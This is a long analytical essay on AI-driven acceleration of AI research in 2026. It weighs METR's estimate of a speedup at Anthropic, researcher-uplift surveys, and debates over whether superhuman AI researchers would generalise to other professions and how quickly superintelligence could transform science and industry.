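Cotra then raised the required uplift to about 10, because ideas get harder to find and faster researchers use up the easy ones sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. A tenfold uplift means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, as if they had ten days for every calendar day. This would help much more than giving each researcher nine assistants. Cotra thinks that the speedup could compound very quickly from there, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

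The conclusion is sensitive to METR's central estimate. If the true speedup is 1.4, which was METR's estimate when it included models from all developers, the same formula gives a required labour uplift of only about 2.6 to 3.2.

### How much faster do researchers say they are?

Cotra's figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and the reported speedup reached 12 times in October 2026. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

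Researchers had doubted Anthropic's figures for months before that. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty people have judging their own productivity. In April, the company's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt found it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

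More objective measures have problems too. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. An earlier METR study of coding found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

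Tadepalli used an uplift of 7 in his first analysis of METR's assessment. He later realised that a company with that uplift should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. The 98% figure assumes that a team's speed grows only with the square root of its size, because people duplicate each other's work. A sevenfold speedup is then equivalent to having 49 times as many people, so one in 49 of the researchers with the AI would work as fast as all of them without it.

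OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind and published the answers in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, losing 40% of its staff slows a team by a factor of about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that an uplift of this size would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%, slightly more than the simple formula gives. He expects the true effect to be only a little higher.

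The OpenAI question is better than a poll that asks people how many times faster AI makes them. It makes them think about what they would give up, so they are less likely to generalise from one task that went unusually well. Tadepalli, for example, wrote his review of METR's assessment in eight hours with AI and thinks it would otherwise have taken a full week, but this fivefold gain came in one burst of work and does not describe his job as a whole.

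Still, the answers do not measure everything AI contributes. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was already useful for research, and the 1.3 covers only what newer models have added since. METR's comparison covers a similar period, so the gap between the two companies is hard to explain. Either Anthropic's researchers get far more out of AI than OpenAI's do, or one of the numbers is badly wrong, and nobody has asked both groups the same question.

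### Other explanations for the speedup

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, Tadepalli notes, not in experiment compute. He thinks faster growth there is very likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli uses, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI helped no more than before. In Cotra's formula, the same doubling would halve the labour uplift needed to explain METR's result.

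This objection casts more doubt on whether AI caused the speedup than on the measured speedup itself. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would still be an indirect cause. But a company can't keep doubling its experiment compute relative to trend for long, so a speedup that depends on chips is less likely to keep growing.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was late to a change that had already happened elsewhere. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous author's page of short LessWrong posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that speedup, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores didn't begin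 rising about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement therefore doubled once, and the same new training method could explain both speedups.

This fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. METR's claim about AI is about what has kept progress fast since then, and its reasons for that claim are redacted.

A single large improvement could also make a trend look steeper than it is. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, scored well above the company's earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited the jump to human research, and suggests that the model may just have been larger than its predecessors. If so, progress could slow again with later models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if progress also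 became about 1.6 times as fast afterwards. On that reading, much of the acceleration remains even after accounting for the jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump alone cannot explain the data, given the scores from unreleased models.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. Many observers, himself included, had written the company off, partly because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic would use their stronger internal models to pull further ahead. DeepMind then released Gemini models that did very well on benchmarks, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If better internal AI gave a company a decisive advantage, this recovery should have been difficult. The recovery is weaker evidence on whether AI speeds up research at all,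 because AI could be helping all three companies, and a company that is behind can copy what others have found.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has also reported signs of acceleration. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not speed up as much.

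In November OpenAI also published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI tested every model on the same portion of its codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

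*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up research. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply all the methods developed in the meantime and much more computing power at once. The steep fall in loss would then reflect OpenAI catching up. OpenAI's survey supports this reading, since a labour uplift of about 1.3 could hardly make loss fall seven times as fast.

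Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Broader capability indices show no matching break in OpenAI's trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. So a model could become much better at predicting text without a similar rise in its benchmark scores.

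### Can AI choose good experiments?

Company-wide trends cannot show which part of research AI has improved. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste directly by separating the choice of experiments from the coding. The AI being tested described each experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported the results, and the first AI then decided what to try next. The first AI had 40 hours on one high-end chip to get the best result it could on each of eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or defending a model against malicious prompts.

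Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding AI. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. An AI that reaches the expert's score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a compute multiplier of 2, because its judgment has the same effect as doubling the chip's speed.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance that improving taste alone would make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030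 to late 2028.

These results are evidence that AI can supply some of the judgment in research as well as write code. But the researchers set the problems in advance, so the AI never had to decide which problem was worth working on, and they deliberately chose tasks that give quick, clear feedback. Feedback from research on a large training run is much slower and less clear.

The models' final scores did not improve any faster over time. From 2023 to 2026, their best result within the time limit, relative to the experts, consistently doubled about every 14.6 months. AI was reaching an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of its final results was improving at the same rate as before. The gain in speed matters to a company that mainly wants known kinds of improvement sooner, but a company that needs discoveries beyond what its experts can make will care more about the quality of the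 final results.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful missing number is how fast Anthropic's experiment compute has grown since October 2025. If compute stayed on its old trend, Tadepalli's main alternative fails and the case for a large labour uplift becomes much stronger. If it doubled relative to that trend, the required uplift falls by half. Anthropic could give the figure to an outside evaluator, who would publish only whether growth was above trend.

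A company could measure uplift by giving randomly chosen teams an older model for a few months, keeping their chips the same, and comparing how much each team improved training efficiency. The test would be expensive, and ideas would spread between teams, but it would measure research progress rather than lines of code or employees' opinions. A survey asking Anthropic's staff OpenAI's question about headcount and computing power would cost almost nothing.

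The rival explanations also imply different rates of progress in 2027. If Anthropic's speedup came from a new training method, its scores should keep rising at about the present rate, which is 29 points a year on dprkay's graph. If it came mostly from a larger model, the rate should fall. If AI is increasingly responsible, each new model should help build the next one sooner, and the rate should rise again even if experiment compute grows no faster than before.

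## Would an AI that excels at AI research soon excel at everything else?

A superhuman AI researcher could still be a poor lawyer, manager or film editor. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff usually assume that such a researcher would soon lead to a top-expert-dominating AI, which would match the best people in those jobs too. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a company can use a superhuman AI researcher to build better AIs, and so quickly get one that could do all white-collar work.

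Tadepalli pointed out in November 2026 that METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic does not settle this question. He finds it plausible that AI will get stuck on "fuzzy" tasks, where good work is hard to define, but says he has not thought about it enough to argue for it. Other writers have argued both sides in detail.

### The case for a quick step

Today's AI needs far more practice than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. If AI needed that much practice for every profession, companies would spend years or decades collecting the data.

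Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that the automated researchers would not rely on today's learning methods. They would first improve those methods until an AI could learn a job from as little experience as a person needs. Such learning is possible, since people already do it.

Davidson thinks people confuse a trained AI with the method that trained it when they worry that a method developed in a data centre, on code and mathematics, might work only for code and mathematics. A neural network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's program AlphaZero used one learning method to master both. Engineers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Patel's example is reasoning models, which companies first developed on high-school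 mathematics and simple coding problems and which are now useful in many other fields.

Davidson also describes how a company could check that its method transfers. It would develop the method on some digital tasks, then test how quickly an AI using it learned very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, accounting software or an old government computer system. It would then add a few real-world tasks and keep revising the method until it worked on those too. AI could build many of the practice environments, which are programs that let a model attempt a task repeatedly and score the result. It could do this because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

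The AI would still need examples of the work in each profession. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Companies may refuse to share such records, since their data often sets them apart from competitors. Davidson expects AI companies to offer very high prices for the data, or to train a separate AI that only the company supplying it can use. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

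Davidson concedes that data problems would slow the explosion itself. AI learned today's research methods from millions of human-written posts and programs, and nothing similar will exist for the methods it invents. It will also run out of better experts to imitate. But he argues that these problems lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. If successive steps would have taken 6, 4 and 2.7 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 9, 6 and 4 months. He would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

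### The case against

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, doubts that better learning methods would help much, because most tasks have no examples yet to learn from. Even an AI that needed only a thousandth as many examples would still need some. The internet is full of advice about running a company, but it has hardly any records of the thousands of small decisions someone made while running one. Code is an exception, because the text is the work itself. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, compares training an AI on advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

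Reed does not think simulations can fill the gap, because an AI in a data centre could not tell whether the skills it practised would work outside it. Programming already has this problem. On SWE-bench, a popular coding test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. In business and politics, success depends on customers and voters whose preferences become known only when someone makes them an offer. An AI that improved itself against simulated customers might keep scoring higher without getting better at selling.

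Companies could collect the missing data, but Reed expects this to be slow. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, the AI would need months of recordings to begin. The first attempt would fail, and researchers would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. Such delays could add several years to takeoff. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI companies, says a shortage of human expertise already limits the work. To train models to resist malicious prompts, for example, the company needs people who are very good at writing such prompts, and there are few to hire.

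The way AI companies train their models also suggests that current methods generalise poorly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that companies were teaching models skills such as using web browsers and Excel one at a time, which would make little sense if they were close to building something that learned as people do. He still considers current models narrow, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he now expects AI research to be one of the skills companies can train this way. An AI with that skill could then find the more general learning method.

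### Where the two sides differ

Davidson and Reed agree that AI would have to learn from the real world before it mastered most jobs, and neither thinks superintelligence is impossible. They disagree about whether this learning would take months or years. Transformer found the same pattern among a wider group of people, with sceptics suggesting delays of perhaps five or twenty years.

They also interpret some of the same evidence differently. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared the text collections and model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Reed cites similar findings as a reason to doubt that AI will learn to make do with less data. Patel finds the result encouraging because the data improved mostly through better filtering and synthetic text, work that AI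 researchers can do without knowing any other field. But filtering works only when there is plenty of text to filter. The result therefore supports fast progress in fields that people have written a lot about, but has little bearing on skills that nobody has recorded.

Slow feedback is a problem for people too. A chief executive may see the results of only two or three ten-year strategies in a career. A top-expert-dominating AI would only need to learn as much from so little evidence as the best executives do, and copies working in a thousand companies could pool what they learned. Reed's argument is therefore weaker against an AI that matches experts in these fields than against one that far surpasses them.

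But running more copies would not show any sooner how a ten-year strategy turns out. The 300 years of experience in Davidson's example would include no project longer than four months. That experience would probably be enough to learn bookkeeping, and might be enough to learn much of a lawyer's work, but it would be a poor way to learn which long-term investments pay off.

### Erdil's position

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts an earlier step in the fast forecasts, which is that AI will rapidly improve itself. In a podcast discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively within three years using a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. By explosively, he meant something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

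Erdil's reason is that the evidence does not justify much confidence that such a feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude, and nobody has seen one do so. Introducing the episode, Patel summarises Erdil's view as a roughly 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, with a median date of 2040 for full automation.

He mainly doubts that AI research can keep accelerating on fixed resources, whereas Reed doubts that a brilliant AI researcher could master other work. The two doubts overlap, because a research loop that keeps needing new data from the outside world can't run at full speed inside a data centre.

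Erdil does expect AI to keep improving. He thinks that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. His dates have also moved much earlier. Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opened with the claim that artificial general intelligence was still three decades away.

### Evidence from 2026

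If AI needs fast, reliable feedback, it should do best where answers are easy to check. Five sets of results from 2026 are relevant to this prediction. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) measures the recent wave of mathematical proofs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on unpublished physics problems, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests it on questions that most people find easy. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared an AI system with doctors. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts judged AI's answers to questions that European executives might face.

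The table lists them roughly from the easiest answers to check to the hardest.

| Field | How to check an answer | Best AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (djbinder) | Run a proof checker | 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems resolved in six months | At most four in any earlier year |
| Theoretical physics (Chandra and colleagues) | Compare a number with the expert's | 49 of 50 problems | About a day or less per problem for a world expert |
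| Simple questions, many about pictures (Kelly and colleagues) | Look again | 98% on a single try | 91% for one person |
| Medical diagnosis (Microsoft AI) | Compare with the recorded diagnosis | 83% of very hard cases, 80% of more typical emergencies | 36% and 47% for generalist doctors |
| Executive decisions (*EuroExec*) | Ask experts to judge | Just over 50% of the easiest questions | Experts did much better |

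AI is furthest ahead of people in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and does worst where experts have to judge the answer. Between these extremes, AI does not consistently do better where answers are easier to check.

**Mathematics.** djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that more of the top 100 were solved in those six months than from 1992 to 2025. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, solved perhaps the most famous of all, the Riemann hypothesis, on November 20. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a large release by OpenAI in October. The company had given a model about 4,000 open problems, and it made progress on 372, solving 63% of those completely and special cases of another 27%. It made no progress on about 90% of the problems, even though mathematics is the field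 that suits it best. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000.

Patel (2026) concedes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI has progressed most in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. That example is poorly supported, since counterexamples make up only 21% of OpenAI's results, and djbinder found that among the top 300 problems they are less common in AI's results than in those of human mathematicians. Patel also quotes a better-supported point from Toby Ord, that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies want methods that work and care little about theory. If so, AI's proofs are good evidence that it could automate AI research, but weaker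 evidence about professions where people must first decide what the problem is.

Specialists wrote the 50 physics problems in TheoPhysEval, many of them by changing the details of a calculation in one of their own recent papers. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. It still solved 46 without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. Chandra and colleagues first marked several correct answers wrong because the specialists had made mistakes. The team ran each system only once, so small differences in score mean little.

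Despite these scores, AI working on its own had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and found a question worth asking. In their experience, AI proposes problems about uninteresting details, and when a problem proves too hard, it is bad at switching to an easier one that is equally interesting. They acknowledge that they have not measured this and that other physicists may have found otherwise.

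**Medicine.** Microsoft's system did far better than the doctors on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests. This is some of the best evidence that AI's abilities extend well beyond code and mathematics, into a profession where a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. But each simulated case came with a recorded diagnosis, and doctors have written a great deal about their work. The doctors in the comparison were also generalists, while a top-expert-dominating AI would have to match the leading specialist in each disease.

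Humanity's First Exam has 544 simple questions, in groups of four similar ones. One question asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers, although anyone can check such an answer by looking. More reasoning hardly helped with visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its reliability score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

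How good AI gets at a task may depend mainly on how cheaply a company can produce practice with reliable scores. A proof checker can mark a million new proofs by itself, but a person usually has to label each photograph or write software that generates pictures with known contents. On this explanation, AI does well in medicine because there are many written cases to learn from, and does badly at executive decisions because there are few records and no agreed answers. That fits Reed's view that AI gets good at what it can practise.

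The exam is weak evidence that AI is less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam doesn't measure how often AI fails at ordinary simple tasks. On their strictest measure, a model must answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries, and the best model did this for 92% of the groups. No one gave people the same test, but someone who got each answer right 91% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 16 answers in a group right only about a fifth of the time.

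The models are also quickly getting better at understanding images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a strict score of 74% on visual questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 90%. The gain could mean that general progress soon removes particular weaknesses, or OpenAI could have trained the newer model specifically on images.

*EuroExec*, which covers executive decisions, is the only one of the five tests that involves disputed judgments, and it appeared in August, before GPT-6 Astra and the other models released that autumn. One older test is limited evidence to weigh against four newer ones. Tests of disputed judgments are less common because researchers need an answer key to score a test easily, so they mostly test the kinds of work that AI can also practice easily. AI may be better at disputed questions than the evidence suggests, or it may be much worse.

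### What would favour each side

Rapid gains in fields where feedback is slow and answers are disputed would be the best evidence for a quick step from AI research to everything else, provided companies had not trained their models specially for those fields. Reed would have trouble explaining it if a model trained mostly on code and mathematics solved nearly all of the easiest *EuroExec* questions. The same score would be much weaker evidence if the company had spent the year paying executives to write example answers.

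An AI company could test how much its models' progress depends on specialised training by leaving one profession, such as town planning, out of that training. Experienced planners would then compare each new model's work with their colleagues' work, without knowing which was which. If the models improved as quickly at planning as at the professions the company did train them for, most of their progress would be coming from general improvements.

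Video games offer an easier test. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a game it has never seen, and Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027. An AI that learned each new game in the few dozen hours a person needs would be the kind of learner Davidson describes. If developers had to train it separately for every game, that would support Reed's view, even if it beat them all.

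It would also support Reed's side if AI took over most AI research and companies still had to buy expert data one profession at a time. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. If learning methods are improving as Davidson expects, each generation of models should need much less expert data than the last to reach a professional standard in a new field. Companies could start measuring this decline now, before they automate their research.

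## How quickly could superintelligence transform science and industry?

If a company had superintelligence running in its data centres, the world would still start with only its existing laboratories, power stations and machine tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI would nevertheless soon produce a hundred years of technological progress in about ten. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that robots and factories would then multiply faster than any industry has before.

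### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not to follow soon after AI can do as much research as people. They reach this conclusion by comparing how fast research effort could grow with how fast it would have to grow for this to happen. If the century after 1925 had been compressed into ten years, the first moon landing would have come in mid-1929, and the United States would have gone from starting the Manhattan Project to bombing Hiroshima in three months.

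Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. As of March 2025, the number of AI workers of a given ability that companies could run was growing an estimated 25-fold a year. Each year, better training methods and larger training runs were reducing the computing power each worker needed to about a tenth, and companies had about 2.5 times as many chips.

This growth makes little difference to science until AI can stand in for researchers. If all human researchers together contribute 1 unit of research effort, the total reaches 2 when AI matches them. In the paper's conservative scenario, companies can no longer increase the size of their training runs, and AI's contribution grows only fivefold a year from then on. The total would be about 6 after one year, 26 after two and 126 after three. Over a decade, AI's contribution would grow ten-million-fold. In the aggressive scenario, it would keep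 growing 25-fold a year, or a hundred-trillion-fold over a decade.

Progress would speed up much less than effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology ∝ S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort and A is the level of technology. As in Tom Davidson's model of software progress, λ accounts for duplicated work and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so 100 times as much effort makes progress about 32 times as fast. They set β at 2.4, so once technology has doubled, the same effort produces progress at about a fifth of the earlier rate.

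With effort growing at 4% a year, the formula gives steady technological growth of 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). Making a century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate. Effort must first jump 21.5-fold (10^(1/0.75)), then grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up as problems get harder. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it must roughly double every year, for a total increase of about 1,000-fold.

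The conservative scenario involves 10,000 times that much growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology would improve about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual rate.

### What the answer depends on

The table repeats the calculation of 620 with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Growth in research effort needed over the decade |
|---|---|
| As in the paper | 620-fold |
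| Researchers duplicate no work (λ = 1) | 290-fold |
| Researchers duplicate much more work (λ = 0.5) | 2,900-fold |
| Equipment and physical labour make up 30% of research and do not grow | 7,400-fold |

The required increase in research effort varies by a factor of about 25, while the two scenarios for AI's research effort differ by a factor of ten million. The answer therefore depends far more on how fast AI effort grows than on any other number in the calculation. Allowing for physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse require a 10,000-fold increase, or about 2.5-fold a year over ten years. Their conclusion would fail only if AI effort grew more slowly than that after matching human effort.

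Changing the formula makes a bigger difference than changing the numbers. In the paper's formula, extra thinking always speeds up research by a predictable amount. In a less favourable version, progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, an idea MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Phil Trammell in a footnote. Researchers in this version first do everything they can in parallel, and the remaining work has to wait for one experiment after another.

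A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then raise technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6% by the end of the decade. Growth would climb gradually, averaging about 10.6% a year, which amounts to 70 years of progress in ten. That would still be a large acceleration, but the calculation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear on this version of the calculation.

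### Experiments and clinical trials

A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, however intelligent its designer. Superintelligence could still increase the number of drugs that succeed in that time. Suppose companies start testing 100 drugs a year and ten of them work. If AI chose candidates well enough that half succeeded, and companies ran ten times as many trials, they would get 500 working drugs a year instead of ten. But each trial would take just as long, so patients might notice little for several years and then see many more new treatments each year.

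MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and high-energy physics would speed up less than mathematics or computational biology. But they argue that the overall pace is an average, so there could be a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. An average like this makes the headline figure less meaningful, because a century of progress made up mostly of mathematics and software would be very different from the one that produced penicillin and jet aircraft.

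Their better reply is that abundant thinking can replace some experiments and improve the rest. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and they estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one. With enough AI labour, a laboratory could also spend the equivalent of millions of years planning a single experiment and analysing its results. But simulation works best where scientists already have good data or a reliable theory. AlphaFold was trained on structures measured in laboratories, and scientists cannot tell from a protein's structure whether a drug that binds to it is safe.

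### Have discoveries sped up so far?

Today's AI is not superintelligent, but it has started to make discoveries, an early sign of how readily extra thinking turns into progress. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compares public records of discoveries before and after January 2026.

Discovery of software vulnerabilities has accelerated sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 36 vulnerabilities in 2026 by late June, compared with nine in all of 2025. The encryption library OpenSSL had 39 by early August, up from six in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly published vulnerabilities rose by 45% on the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Exploitation often comes months or years later, so the gap may close.

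METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but the change was hard to measure. Researchers posted twice as many combinatorics papers in July as in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. The wave of solutions to famous problems that autumn removed most of the doubt about the acceleration.

METR found no clear acceleration across seven long-running records in optimisation, which means making a known procedure faster or more efficient. The chess program Stockfish, for example, was still gaining about 50 rating points a year from better software, as it had since 2013. METR found this puzzling because researchers using AI had cheaply set new records on several individual problems.

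One of the seven records has changed greatly since then. It is the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying two very large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements by people after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to about 2.3713. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined, and proved that it can go no lower. The result is theoretical and does not by itself make any real computer faster.

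METR suggests several reasons why some fields have sped up more than others, including how much people spend on AI in each field and how much companies keep secret. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that it probably still contains some mistakes. The study doesn't cover laboratory science, because chemists and biologists seldom have a single number that tracks their progress. It is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up discovery where a computer can check the result, but it doesn't show whether AI can do the same for drugs or materials.

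### Factories that build factories

A shortage of laboratories would matter less if machines could build more of them. Today a company that doubles its machinery also needs more workers to run it, and it can't manufacture them. If robots could do all the physical work, including mining, construction and making more robots, industry could produce both the machinery and the labor it needs to grow.

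Davidson and Hadshar expect the transformation of industry to start later than the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, but it has to build each robot. They divide the process into three stages.

1. AI directs human workers. Cameras and earpieces could let it give each worker advice in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs into manual work would double it again, for a gain of about tenfold.
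2. Robots replace the human workers and build more robots.
3. Very small machines assemble products from molecules. This stage is by far the most speculative.

The speed of the second stage depends on how long factory capacity takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment, so if all of that went into new factories, capacity would double in about two years. They think superhuman management would shorten this to a year or less. They also consider a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. After adding the cost of building new factories quickly, they again arrive at about a year. They call the work a rough research note, and at one point put the initial doubling time at "a few years".

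In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes a more detailed estimate using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. A machinery factory needs steel, for example, and a steel mill needs ore, electricity and more machinery. Binder follows all these purchases to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself with present-day methods. The table adds one obstacle at a time to this estimate, for factories that run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance.

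| What the estimate includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels | 1 year |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, according to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, compared with about every thousand years in the farming era. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years.

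Small differences in doubling time soon become large differences in output. After five years, an industry that doubles every year is 32 times its original size, while one that doubles every two years is only 5.7 times as large. The starting size matters just as much. If the self-building part of the economy begins at 1% of present industrial output, after five years it reaches 32% in the first case and only about 6% in the second, which an outside observer could see as a fast-growing but minor industry.

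Binder therefore treats the build-up separately, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more. Total production would take several years to double once. Investors would outbid everyone else for equipment and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first.

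Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, for example, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months, so the number of robots would rise about 500-fold in a little over five years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider this kind of loop more likely to sustain itself than the one in software. Twice as many factories can make twice as many goods without any new ideas, so any improvement makes growth accelerate.

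The eventual speed is much harder to estimate. Davidson and Hadshar suggest doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison is imperfect because rats don't have to build chip factories or grow their own food. Davidson and Hadshar also extend the trend in falling costs over a billionfold increase in robot production, which gives a doubling time of a few days in their conservative version and less than a second in their aggressive one. These results suggest that the trend should not be extended that far.

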